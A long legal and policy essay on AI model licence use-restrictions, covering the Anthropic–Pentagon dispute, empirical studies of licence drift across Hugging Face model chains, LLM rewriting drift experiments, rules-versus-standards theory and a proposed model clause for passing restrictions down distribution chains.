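The Department's view is less clear. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. He also signed papers dated 3 March that designated the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created with hostile saboteurs in mind. The next morning, Michael read Anthropic's latest draft and emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

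Part of the argument about a veto was about who would decide on exceptions. Michael said in court papers that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. He treated this as a demand for an approval role in operations. Anthropic denies asking for that role, and the California court found no evidence that it sought any operational restriction beyond the usage policy. Exceptions would have made the bans more flexible, but a military commander is unlikely to accept having to call a supplier during an operation.

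### What the courts decided

Neither court that heard Anthropic's challenges had to decide whether any of these wordings were equivalent. On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The judge also noted that the Department was free to choose another supplier, so Anthropic had no right to make it accept the two bans.

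A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a different statute, that bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that using Claude in its systems was a security risk. The majority left it to the president and the defense secretary to balance the risks.

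That ruling has started an argument about text and purpose. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words showed which threats it had in mind. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant the request.

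### What remains secret

In March, The Intercept (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor the government would release their contract. It later sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages about the Department's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February with a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. Readers would probably need that section to check OpenAI's claim that its controls make up for looser wording.

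Two of the OpenAI documents show the Department asking the company to minimise the model's refusals. OpenAI and the Department responded that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. OpenAI says the signed agreement includes its red lines, but outsiders can compare only the sentences it has published. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no request to minimise refusals, but The Intercept was still waiting for the papers on their classified deployments.

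## Do restrictions weaken as they pass down a chain?

SQLCoder and MoeSharpV1 were each one step from the model they built on. Researchers have traced licences across hundreds of thousands of such steps and found that they often change from restrictive to permissive. But the researchers mostly compared licence labels, not the wording of restrictions, so they learned much more about dropped restrictions than about rewritten ones.

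### From models to applications

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected metadata for 1.6 million models and searched GitHub for code repositories that use the popular ones. After checking that each repository's code loads a model, they had 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. They sorted licences into categories, including one for machine-learning licences, and compared each model's licence category with those of the repositories that use it.

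Only 0.4% of links from models with machine-learning licences led to a repository that also had one. Nearly all the others led to repositories with permissive licences. Overall, the researchers counted 35.5% of model-to-repository links as violations of the model's licence.

That percentage depends heavily on which licences count as compatible. The researchers checked the same links against two other compatibility tables, one from the European Commission and one from PeaTMOSS, an earlier study of how software projects use models.

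| Link | Violations, researchers' own table | European Commission's table | PeaTMOSS table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to repository | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to repository | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

Jewitt and colleagues consider their table more accurate because it covers machine-learning licences, which tables for ordinary software handle badly. But 109,214 of their 128,568 violations come from one combination, a permissively licensed repository using a model under a machine-learning licence. Without that combination, the violation rate would fall from 35.5% to 5.3%.

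That combination can be lawful. A developer may put their own code under the MIT licence while the model stays under OpenRAIL, as long as they pass on the model's terms where its licence requires it. The researchers scanned licence and notice files, so the 0.4% suggests that few developers included those terms there. But many may have had no duty to. Code that loads a model by name usually downloads the weights from Hugging Face to the user's computer, so the repository never contains the model, and the repository's developer isn't clearly a distributor.

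*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, has the same limitation. It traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Machine-learning licences kept their category in 4.2% of steps from model to application. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 dropped StarCoder's licence category.

The rise from 0.4% to 4.2% doesn't show that compliance improved. The newer audit covers only models with declared training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. It also counts chains, so a model trained on twenty datasets can be counted twenty times for each application that uses it.

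### From one model to the next

Links between models are better evidence about flow-down duties, because someone who uploads a fine-tuned model is clearly distributing it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that the licence label changed in 15% of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models.

Laufer and colleagues ordered the twenty most common licences so that 84% of changes went from a licence earlier in the order to a later one. Gemma's licence, two Llama licences and two OpenRAIL licences come first, while the last eight are mainly permissive licences and copyleft licences, which require derivatives to stay under the same terms. They conclude that licences drift from restrictive and commercial terms towards permissive and copyleft ones.

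But the researchers chose the order to fit the changes they had observed, so the 84% doesn't measure lost restrictions. MIT comes ninth, ahead of BLOOM's licence, Llama 3.3's and a generic OpenRAIL label, all of which restrict use, so some changes that follow the order add restrictions. The overall trend is still fairly clearly toward fewer restrictions, especially at the top of the list, where Gemma's licence most often changes to Apache 2.0 or MIT.

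Chae and colleagues conclude that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for use restrictions, because it grants broad rights unconditionally, doesn't require users to accept it, and contains a complete list of conditions for redistribution. A fine-tuned StarCoder under plain Apache 2.0 would therefore contradict Attachment A, unless its developer had attached restrictions that the label doesn't include, as Defog later did.

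Licence labels rarely change more than once in a chain. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 60,965 chains of models with declared licences. None of the fifteen most common licence patterns contained more than two different licences, and 59% of the chains used Apache 2.0 throughout.

They also classed 87 of the 250 patterns they found as incompatible. A pattern that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs thousands of times, so this doesn't mean that a third of models break their licences. Under their rules, any change from a RAIL to another kind of licence counts as a loss of restrictions, although BigCode lets distributors use any licence with equivalent restrictions.

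### What the labels hide

A distributor who used BigCode's option (b) would probably write a custom licence or put the restrictions in its terms of service. The 2026 chain audit by Jewitt and colleagues couldn't match 495 of 765 licence names to a category, and excluded the chains that contained them, about 12% of all chains. It grouped the label "other" with missing licences. The audit could therefore have excluded a rewrite or counted it as no licence, whether the rewrite was careful or careless.

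McDuff and colleagues compared the wording of licences from different organisations, such as Meta and Google, by counting shared two-word sequences. They did not compare a parent model's restrictions with its child's, so their percentages measure how much drafters' language overlaps but don't show whether anyone weakened a restriction.

Omission is probably much more common than rewording. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models with permissive labels, mostly under licences that require distributors to include the licence text, and found that 95.8% of the models lacked the full text. Even when a model had both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept the notice. Developers who don't copy a short standard file are unlikely to draft fourteen equivalent restrictions.

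Some developers fix licence conflicts when told about them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, reported 60 conflicts to developers, who confirmed 11 and fixed eight. Four of the fixed conflicts were in MIT-licensed projects that used OpenRAIL models, which suggests carelessness more than a wish to escape the restrictions.

The same researchers found conflicts in 52% of 68,778 chains, but these included missing licences and differences between MIT and Apache 2.0, neither of which involves use restrictions. Their method records whether a licence allows, forbids or requires something, so it would probably miss an added "intentionally", which narrows a restriction without removing it.

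### How small changes add up

Suppose every distributor rewrites the restrictions, and each new version is close to the one before. The last version may still be far from the original, because A can resemble B, and B can resemble C, without A resembling C. Here is an invented example based on BigCode's restriction on automated decisions.

| Version | What it forbids | What it newly allows |
|---|---|---|
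| Original | Fully automated decisions in asylum cases | |
| First rewrite | Fully automated *final* decisions in asylum cases | Automated orders to detain someone until a hearing |
| Second rewrite | Fully automated final decisions *to refuse asylum* | Automated withdrawal of asylum already granted |
| Third rewrite | Fully automated final decisions to refuse asylum *without a right of appeal* | Automated refusals that the applicant can appeal |

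A distributor could defend each edit as a clarification. But in a country where every applicant can appeal, the third version forbids almost nothing.

The effect is easy to calculate if each rewrite may lose up to 5% of the uses that its immediate parent forbids. After n rewrites, the share of the original's coverage that remains could be as low as

(1 − 0.05)ⁿ

which is about 77% after five rewrites and less than half after fourteen. If the baseline is always the original, and no rewrite may lose more than 5% of it, at least 95% remains however long the chain gets.

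The 77% figure assumes that each distributor removes something different. If two distributors in a row add "intentionally" to the same restriction, the second edit removes nothing more. The losses also build up only if chains are long, and some are. Laufer and colleagues describe a family of 147 models descended from IBM's Granite 3.1 that spans five generations.

BigCode's clause requires a rewritten restriction to have the same purpose as the one it replaces, so every rewrite in a chain would keep the original purpose if each drafter identified it correctly. But someone who sees only the first rewrite has to infer the purpose from its wording. If that rewrite forbids only intended discrimination, the next drafter will reasonably conclude that its purpose was never to prevent accidental discrimination, as in the hiring tool.

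### Which baseline does BigCode's text set?

Suppose company A gets StarCoder from BigCode and rewrites the list of restrictions in Attachment A. Company B gets the model from A and rewrites A's list. Company C gets it from B and wants to distribute it with a new list of its own. Which earlier list does C's have to match?

Paragraph 5.1(b) refers to "the restrictions in Attachment A", and Attachment A is part of BigCode's licence. If that licence binds C, C's restrictions must be compared with BigCode's original list, however much A and B have changed it. C might then have to impose stricter restrictions on its customers than B imposed on C. If C's restrictions fell short of the original list, C couldn't defend them by showing that it had copied B's list faithfully.

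But BigCode's licence may not bind C. If C's permission comes from B rather than BigCode, C's duties depend largely on its contract with B. A's contract with B need not contain the flow-down duty in paragraph 5, so B may never have promised A that it would bind anyone else, and C may never have promised B that it would follow the restrictions. On that reading, C has no contractual baseline.

A careful company could also create a moving baseline by accident. Suppose A does copy paragraph 5 into its contract, but replaces "Attachment A" with "Schedule 2", which contains A's own list. B now has to match A's list, and if B adapts the clause in the same way, C has to match B's. Losses could then compound even though every company could truthfully report that it had passed on an equivalence clause.

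BigCode's text is best read as making the original list the standard for any rewording, because paragraph 5.1(b) names that list and permits rewording only by reference to it. If copyright covers the weights, C also needs permission that traces back to BigCode, and A and B can't waive BigCode's conditions. But C can follow this reading only if it has the original list. Each distributor should have enclosed a copy of the licence, but many models lack licence texts, so copies seem to go missing often. C could look up the licence online if it knew that its model came from StarCoder.

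Version 1 therefore has a fixed baseline, but unlike the 2022 licence, it has no reliable way to pass the duty to use that baseline down the chain.

### Why distributors would narrow restrictions

Commercial incentives make distributors more likely to weaken restrictions than to strengthen them. A customer who wants to do something a restriction forbids may refuse to sign, and the distributor immediately loses a sale. The people the restriction protects, such as asylum seekers, usually aren't customers and don't take part in the negotiation. The distributor also has little to fear from the licensor, who will probably never see the contract. BigCode itself narrowed several restrictions when it wanted a more commercially viable licence.

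Competition could weaken restrictions even if distributors had no bias. Suppose the original terms forbid 100 uses, and five companies offering the same model forbid 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110. The average is still 100, but a customer with a borderline use will look for the company that allows it, most likely the one that forbids 90. If that customer then builds a product and distributes it, the next part of the chain starts from the weakest list.

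A company that hosts a model also has reasons to strengthen restrictions. It doesn't want criminal customers or bad publicity, so it may add restrictions of its own. A host probably wouldn't drop a ban on malware, for example, because malware could lead to a police investigation. The restrictions most likely to weaken are those that protect only outsiders and rule out uses that respectable customers would pay for.

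Laufer and colleagues similarly suggest that licence labels change because pressure towards openness, from the market and from developers' habits, outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Their data also fit another hypothesis, which is that in some cases software wrote the model card and the developer never thought about the licence. A child model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivative models have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

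### What happens when lawyers copy clauses

Contract lawyers have copied one another's clauses for much longer than AI developers have. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, studied the *pari passu* clause in government bonds, a country's promise that the bond will rank equally with its other debts. Lawyers copied the clause from one bond to the next until it had lost much of its agreed meaning, and small variations in wording appeared and persisted.

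Some versions of the clause promised only equal rank, but Argentina's also had a sentence about its payment obligations, and that variation turned out to be expensive. When Argentina paid investors who had accepted new bonds and refused to pay those who had held out, the holdouts sued. In 2012, a federal appeals court in New York ruled in their favour, relying partly on the sentence about payment.

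Exact copying therefore preserves the words of a clause but not necessarily anyone's understanding of them. The bond lawyers also had no official text to return to, and usually worked from a recent deal. A distributor with BigCode's original list can check a rewritten restriction against it. But the comparison doesn't show that restrictions get weaker, since the variation in Argentina's clause made its promise stronger.

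Lawyers also rewrite clauses they could have copied. Anderson and Manns (2017), in *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements*, used software to compare thousands of agreements for the purchase of American public companies and identify the earlier agreements each was based on. They found that lawyers had extensively rewritten even routine provisions, a practice they call "editorial churning". Much of this rewriting had no obvious benefit for the client.

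Merger agreements are a favourable case because expensive lawyers on both sides read every draft, whereas nobody represents BigCode when a distributor edits its terms of service. A needless edit may not weaken a restriction, but each one is another chance to do so by mistake.

### What happens when language models rewrite a text repeatedly

A distributor may well ask a language model to fit the restrictions into its standard contract, and the next distributor may do the same. Several experiments have tested what happens to other kinds of text when models rewrite them in sequence.

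In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news item, translated through Thai, originally reported that the authorities had fined a lorry driver after his load fell off and wrecked a passing car. In the version from the tenth round, a bus was fined. In the version from the hundredth, a small car was compensated after a rock hit it. A similar error in a restriction could change whom it binds. Errors built up much more slowly through French than through Thai.

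Paraphrasing within one language seems to be more stable. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) compared each paraphrase with the original text and found that similarity dropped after the first paraphrase, but then stayed roughly level with most models. A restriction could therefore lose most of its similarity to the original in the first distributor's rewrite.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more varied results over 50 rounds of rephrasing. When word selection was partly random, some texts kept drifting, while others settled into short cycles. The similarity scores compare each version with the one just before it, so they can stay high even as a text moves far from the original. A licence with a moving baseline has the same weakness.

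The most demanding test comes from a more recent paper, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). The researchers gave 19 models reversible editing tasks, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and merging it again. A perfect model would have restored the original document after every pair of edits. They scored the result against the original, a fixed baseline. The last column below shows the score each model would have reached if it had kept losing content at the rate of its first two edits.

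| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Score after 20 edits at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |

All five models lost content more slowly than a constant rate predicts, so the compounding formula overestimates the loss here. But the losses still accumulated, and early scores predicted later ones poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two edits but were 16 points apart after twenty. A distributor who tests a model on one rewrite can't assume that it will be as accurate over a whole chain.

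These experiments probably overstate the risk from accidental errors in a licence. Restrictions are much shorter than the documents in the editing test, newer models should make fewer mistakes, and a lawyer may read the result. Mohamed and colleagues also found that less randomness and stricter instructions reduced distortion. However, no customer was asking the models for an exception in these experiments.

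Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe. In a list of restrictions, a simple count can understate such errors. A model that reproduces thirteen of BigCode's fourteen restrictions perfectly but leaves out the ban on fully automated decisions in courts and asylum cases would still score 93%.

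## Should a licence require exact copying or the same purpose?

A licensor could avoid most of these losses by requiring every distributor to copy the restrictions word for word. Lawyers call this a rule, because the licensor settles its content before anyone acts. A duty to "accomplish the same purpose" is a standard, which gets much of its content when someone judges a particular case. Korobkin (2000) gives a speed limit of 65 miles per hour as an example of a rule, because only the driver's speed matters. A law against driving faster than is reasonable would be a standard, because someone would have to consider the traffic, weather and road.

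### What rules and standards cost

Louis Kaplow, an American law professor, argues in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to work out the details in advance. Standards cost more to use, because every judge and everyone who wants to comply has to work out what they require. A rule is therefore the better choice when many people will use it.

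For a licence, this argument gives a break-even number of distributors:

n = D / [(aₛ − aᵣ) + q(jₛ − jᵣ)]

Here D is the extra cost of drafting the more precise text, a is what each distributor spends on legal advice, q is the chance of a dispute and j is its cost. The subscripts s and r stand for the standard and the rule.

A duty to copy is unusual because its D is almost zero. The licensor has to write the restrictions anyway, and "copy Attachment A" is shorter than option (b). On these costs alone, copying is better even with one distributor. The formula is more useful for deciding how precise an equivalence test should be. Suppose BigCode could have spent $30,000 adding purposes and examples to its restrictions. This figure and the others are invented.

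| | "Same purpose" alone | With purposes and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extra drafting | $0 | $30,000 |
| Advice for each distributor | $2,000 | $800 |
| Expected cost of disputes for each distributor | 1% of $100,000 = $1,000 | 1% of $60,000 = $600 |
| Total with 5 distributors | $15,000 | $37,000 |
| Total with 200 distributors | $600,000 | $310,000 |

The precise version saves $1,600 per distributor, so it becomes cheaper once there are 19 distributors. Even if nobody sued, it would break even at 25 distributors, because they need advice whether or not there is a dispute. It isn't worth it for a university that shares a small model with five partners, but it probably would have been for BigCode.

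Some distributors will guess what a vague test requires instead of paying for legal advice. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow a norm if they can cheaply find out what it requires. When a distributor guesses wrong, the harm falls on the people the restriction should have protected, so it doesn't appear in anyone's legal budget.

### Is a menu better than either?

The formula leaves out the cost of fitting Attachment A into an existing contract, which is why BigCode offers option (b). Suppose copying the restrictions would cost one company $5,000 in redrafting and negotiation, while rewriting them would cost $2,000. That company will rewrite them, but a start-up with no standard contract can copy them for almost nothing. Letting distributors choose therefore suits them at least as well as requiring either option.

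But the company has no reason to count losses to outsiders. If its rewrite exposes job applicants or asylum seekers to more than $3,000 of harm, the menu has made things worse overall. The case for option (b) therefore depends on a test strict enough to keep those losses small.

Copying is inconvenient largely because of its format, and BigCode already allows distributors to put the restrictions in product documentation. A company could copy Attachment A word for word there and leave its main contract unchanged. Rewording is more useful to a company that already has similar restrictions and doesn't want customers to follow two overlapping lists.

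### When copying goes wrong

Rules can cover too much and too little at the same time. *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy, 1976) discusses a minimum age of 21 for making binding contracts. If the aim is to protect immature people, the rule excludes some mature twenty-year-olds and fails to protect some immature adults. Law professor Kathleen Sullivan described standards as a way around this problem, because they let the decision-maker apply the underlying principle directly to the facts. However, two decision-makers may apply the same principle differently.

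A duty to copy the exact words is too strict if it stops a distributor from making the restrictions clearer by changing "You" to "the Customer and its contractors". A contract can also reproduce the words but lose their meaning. This could easily happen under option (a), which requires only paragraph 4 and Attachment A, because BigCode defines "Harm", "Use" and "Model" in paragraph 1. A distributor who pastes only the required parts leaves "Harming others" undefined, so a customer could argue that ruining someone's reputation doesn't count. Paragraph 4 also makes compliance a condition of "the grants in this License Agreement", which makes little sense in a contract for an online service that grants no copyright licence.

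The recipient should also have the original licence, with its definitions, but the distributor's contract may define the same terms differently. A better copying rule would cover the definitions and list the changes a distributor may make, such as replacing "You" with the customer's name. Kaplow treats precision and detail as separate choices, so a rule doesn't have to be crude.

Even a licensor that insisted on exact copying would have to judge some changes. For example, a French company may need its contract in French, and the licensor would have to decide whether the translated restrictions mean the same as the English ones.

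The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that rules and standards converge in use. *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (Schauer, 2005) focuses on how people turn standards into rules. A lawyer who has reviewed ten rewrites of Attachment A will probably have a checklist, such as keeping all fourteen restrictions and never adding "intentionally". A licensor with a strict copying rule, in turn, will start accepting translations and corrected typing errors. The two approaches still differ in who writes the checklist. Under option (b), every distributor's lawyers write their own, usually in private, so 200 distributors may follow 200 different checklists.

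### What a vague term leaves to the court

In *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006), the American law professors Robert Scott and George Triantis defend vague terms in contracts. They compare a promise to deliver a widget weighing ten pounds with a promise to deliver one of "merchantable quality". A court can weigh the first widget. To judge the second, it must first choose a proxy, a fact it can check that stands in for quality. The vague term saves the parties money when they write the contract but may cost them more if they end up in court.

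In one of their examples, the brewer Falstaff had promised to use its "best efforts" to sell Ballantine beer. When the seller of the Ballantine brand sued, the judge measured Falstaff's efforts against the sales of two similar brewers. A judge applying BigCode's test could likewise compare a rewrite with other distributors' contracts, but those contracts would be a poor proxy if most distributors had already weakened the restrictions.

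Vagueness can make a term harder to exploit. Scott and Triantis cite the economist Canice Prendergast's observation that baseball teams rarely pay players per home run, because a player might then try for home runs when the team needed something else. Similarly, a distributor who knew which forty uses a judge would check could forbid only those. If the distributor doesn't know, writing a faithful restriction is safer.

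This defence is weaker for model licences than for ordinary contracts. Scott and Triantis think courts are best placed to choose the proxy when the choice depends on later events, especially if the uncertainty ends before a party has to perform. But a distributor has to choose its wording before it knows what its customers will do with the model, so a judge's hindsight comes too late to help it.

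Vagueness also makes it harder for lawsuits to deter bad rewrites. Suppose a faithful rewrite would cost the distributor $5,000 in lost sales, and losing in court would cost it $50,000. If courts never made mistakes, a 10% chance of being sued would be enough to make a faithful rewrite worthwhile. Now suppose the test is so vague that courts reject only 75% of faulty rewrites and wrongly reject 25% of faithful ones, and licensors sue over both equally often. The chance of being sued would then have to be 20% to have the same effect. The real chance is probably far below both figures, so clearer wording alone wouldn't deter a distributor who was willing to break the licence.

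Almendares and Gilbert argue in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (2021) that a vague standard can work better than a clear rule when enforcement is weak. People who see a state ignore breaches of a clear rule learn that it can't or won't enforce the law. If it ignores a possible breach of a standard, they can't be sure, because officials may have thought the conduct was legal, so some people will keep complying.

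The same could be true of licensors. If BigCode ignores a rewritten restriction, other distributors can't tell whether it approved of the wording or never saw it. But both options clearly forbid releasing a StarCoder model with no restrictions, so when a developer does this, everyone can see whether BigCode objects. Omission is probably much more common than rewording, so distributors are likely to learn how little enforcement there is anyway.

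### A standard without cases

The main objection to option (b) is that no court has ruled on reworded AI restrictions, so distributors face the drawbacks of a standard without the precedents that normally make it clearer. Kaplow recognises that precedents can turn a standard into something like a rule. If a judge ruled that adding "intentionally" changes a restriction's purpose, for example, the next distributor would know not to add it.

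Court rulings don't always lead to better-drafted contracts, though. Adams (2014), in *Dysfunction in Contract Drafting*, recalls that in 2000 a judge gave the *pari passu* clause in government bonds a new meaning. In a large majority of later deals, the drafters didn't try to revise the clause. So even if a court interpreted "the same purpose", distributors might keep using their old contracts.

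BigCode's defenders can also reply that a stricter licence would put companies off, but the evidence is mixed. McDuff and colleagues found that the share of licensed Hugging Face repositories under RAIL licences grew from 1% in September 2022 to 24%, or 41,700 repositories, in January 2024. Many were image generators that followed Stable Diffusion, whose licence has no equivalence clause. A duty to pass on the same restrictions evidently didn't deter these developers. But a hobbyist can copy a licence file more easily than a company can change a contract with a bank. RAIL models also had a smaller share of downloads than of repositories.

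Uncertainty can put developers off too. McDuff and colleagues note that DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions but R1 under the MIT licence. They think such switches reflect developers' unease about restrictions that nobody has standardised or tested in court. A vague equivalence clause adds to that uncertainty, so it may deter some of the developers its flexibility would attract.

The objection rules out a bare "same purpose" test, but not all rewording. A licensor can publish examples itself instead of waiting for a judge. If it is unwilling to do that, it should require exact copying and let distributors choose the format.

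### Repairs and their costs

Stating the purpose of each restriction would reduce argument over how broadly to describe that purpose. Scott and Triantis note that parties sometimes include such a statement in a contract's preamble to guide the courts. BigCode would need only fourteen sentences, but its thirteen co-authors would have to agree on them, and they might disagree about restriction (l), on discrimination. It would still be better for the drafters to settle that disagreement once than to leave every distributor to argue about it later.

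Examples are easier to check than purposes. Under each restriction, the licensor could list three uses that any rewrite must still forbid. The 42 examples would take up a page or two. A distributor could use a language model as a first screen and have a lawyer review the doubtful results. However, a distributor might write restrictions that covered the examples and little else. Courts might also read the list as narrowing the restriction. Scott and Triantis describe one principle under which listing some things implies the exclusion of others, and another under which general words next to a list cover only similar things. The licensor should therefore choose varied examples and state that they don't limit the restriction. It should also keep the purpose test, which would catch a rewrite that covers only the examples.

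The simplest fix is a sentence in the distributor's contract saying that the original restrictions prevail over weaker ones. It should also say that this applies when the distributor's list omits a restriction, because a customer could argue that a list with no mention of asylum doesn't conflict with a ban on automated asylum decisions. But customers would then have to read both lists, which removes some of the benefit of rewriting. A distributor might accept this if its own list were a readable summary for everyday use and the original mattered only in a dispute.

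Requiring everyone to compare their wording with the original would stop small losses from compounding along a chain. This would work only if each contract passed the requirement on. Companies near the end of a chain could also lose customers by imposing stricter terms than they had received.

Notifying the licensor would reveal rewrites it would otherwise never see. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) warns that licensors need to consider how they will detect violations and be prepared to enforce their terms. Notice would help the licensor detect bad wording, but not misuse. If 200 distributors each sent one new version a year and each version took an hour to review, the licensor would need 200 hours a year, or about five working weeks. A research project may not have anyone to do this, and might not exist in a few years. If distributors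 published their restrictions at a permanent address, customers, researchers and the licensor could read them, and no one would have a duty to reply. Companies with confidential contracts could publish just the restrictions.

A cure period, which lets a distributor correct its wording without losing its licence, makes a vague test fairer. But a distributor can then use weak terms until someone notices, and for another month after that. Limiting the cure to a distributor's first failure on a particular restriction would discourage this. The licensor would still give up some bargaining power, but this is a small loss because it mainly wants better wording.

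A named decider could settle disputes faster than a court, as approval systems in other fields suggest. If an expert charged $3,000 per decision, the cost would be $6,000 in a year when two distributors had disputes. Publishing the decisions would gradually clarify what "the same purpose" means, which court cases haven't done. The contract also needs a fallback in case the expert retires or the organisation closes. Scott and Triantis describe a contract that tied the price of jet fuel to a published oil price. When regulation stopped that price from tracking the market, the court refused to choose a substitute.

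### Tools for standard wording

Licensors can already assemble restrictions from standard clauses. The RAIL License Generator, launched in March 2024, has ten mandatory clauses and fifteen optional ones. By May 2025, McDuff and colleagues had counted 308 licences, excluding obvious tests, and found that about half the users had customised their choice of clauses. Each licence has a unique identifier and a code showing which version of the template it came from, so anyone comparing two licences can look up exactly what each licensor selected.

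Fifteen optional clauses allow 2¹⁵, or 32,768, different combinations, but it is easy to see how two licences differ, such as when only one includes the clause on military surveillance. Free rewording allows far more variation and makes licences harder to compare.

McDuff and colleagues call this approach "standardized customization". They argue that developers need different restrictions for different uses, such as medicine, but that too many licences confuse people and weaken the restrictions' effect. They interviewed four developers who had released projects with use restrictions. One lacked the expertise and resources to adapt a licence, and another avoided modifying an open-source licence because people would struggle to tell the versions apart. Four developers are too few to represent the whole field, but their complaints are plausible, and a distributor who rewrites BigCode's list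 faces the same difficulties.

The generator helps a licensor choose restrictions for a new licence. It doesn't determine whether a bank's existing terms match those restrictions, so it doesn't solve the distributor's problem. A distributor could use it to build a contract from standard clauses, but only if the original licensor had used the same set. A dropped clause would then be immediately obvious.

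The engineering association IEEE has also published a standard for responsible AI licences, IEEE 2840. McDuff and colleagues expect that it could make licences more consistent and easier to track. Shared definitions of terms such as "Use" and "Harm" would help, since a contract could cite them by version number. But licensors still couldn't tell from consistent terms how customers use a model. McDuff and colleagues consider tools for tracking compliance severely lacking, and suggest methods such as model fingerprinting, which could show that an unlabelled model came from StarCoder, so the licensor would know whose contract to ask for.

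### A model clause

The repairs fit into a clause short enough for an ordinary licence:

1. You may pass on the restrictions in Attachment A word for word, together with their definitions, or in your own words.
2. If you use your own words, your version must serve the stated purpose of each restriction and forbid every example listed under it. The examples do not limit the restriction. New restrictions do not make up for weaker ones.
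3. Compare your version with Attachment A, even if you received the model under different wording.
4. Your contract must include Attachment A and its definitions, and state that they apply wherever your version is weaker or silent. It must also require anyone who shares the model to follow this clause.
5. Publish your version at a permanent address before you share the model. The licensor's silence is not approval.
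6. If the licensor notifies you of a fault, you keep your licence if you correct it within 30 days. You may use this right once for each restriction.
7. If you dispute the fault within those 30 days, the expert named in Attachment B will decide and publish reasons. Use the original wording until then. If no expert is available, a court will decide.

Attachment A would need a purpose and examples for each restriction. The entry on discrimination could use the scope of BigCode's 2022 text. Version 1 covers only intended discrimination, so it would allow the hiring tool even if distributors passed the restriction on unchanged.

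| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Any use intended to discriminate, or that has the effect of discriminating, against people based on legally protected characteristics |
| Purpose | To protect people from worse treatment because of those characteristics, whether or not anyone intends it |
| Example | A hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, although nobody designed it to |
| Example | A landlord uses a model to reject applicants of a particular religion |
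| Example | A lender's model charges disabled customers more for the same risk |

Suppose a distributor shortens the restriction to "any use intended to discriminate". The new wording doesn't forbid the hiring tool, which is the first example, so the rewrite fails. Nobody has to decide how broadly to state the purpose or whether the drafters cared more about misuse than bias. The distributor can correct the wording within 30 days. In the meantime, the original restriction prevails under the employer's contract, so the employer still may not use the tool.

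If the distributor also ignores paragraph 4 of the model clause, the licensor may have a contract claim against only the distributor. Publication makes the weak wording easier to find, but the distributor may publish nothing.

The harder case is a rewrite that requires employers to test ranking tools for gaps between groups and correct any that the job doesn't justify. An employer who found that women ranked below equally qualified men would have to fix the tool. But an employer who tested it on too few applicants could miss the gap and still comply with the rewrite, even though using the tool would breach the original restriction. The expert could reject the wording for that reason, and the distributor could then add a sentence forbidding use of the tool whenever such a gap exists, even if testing missed it.
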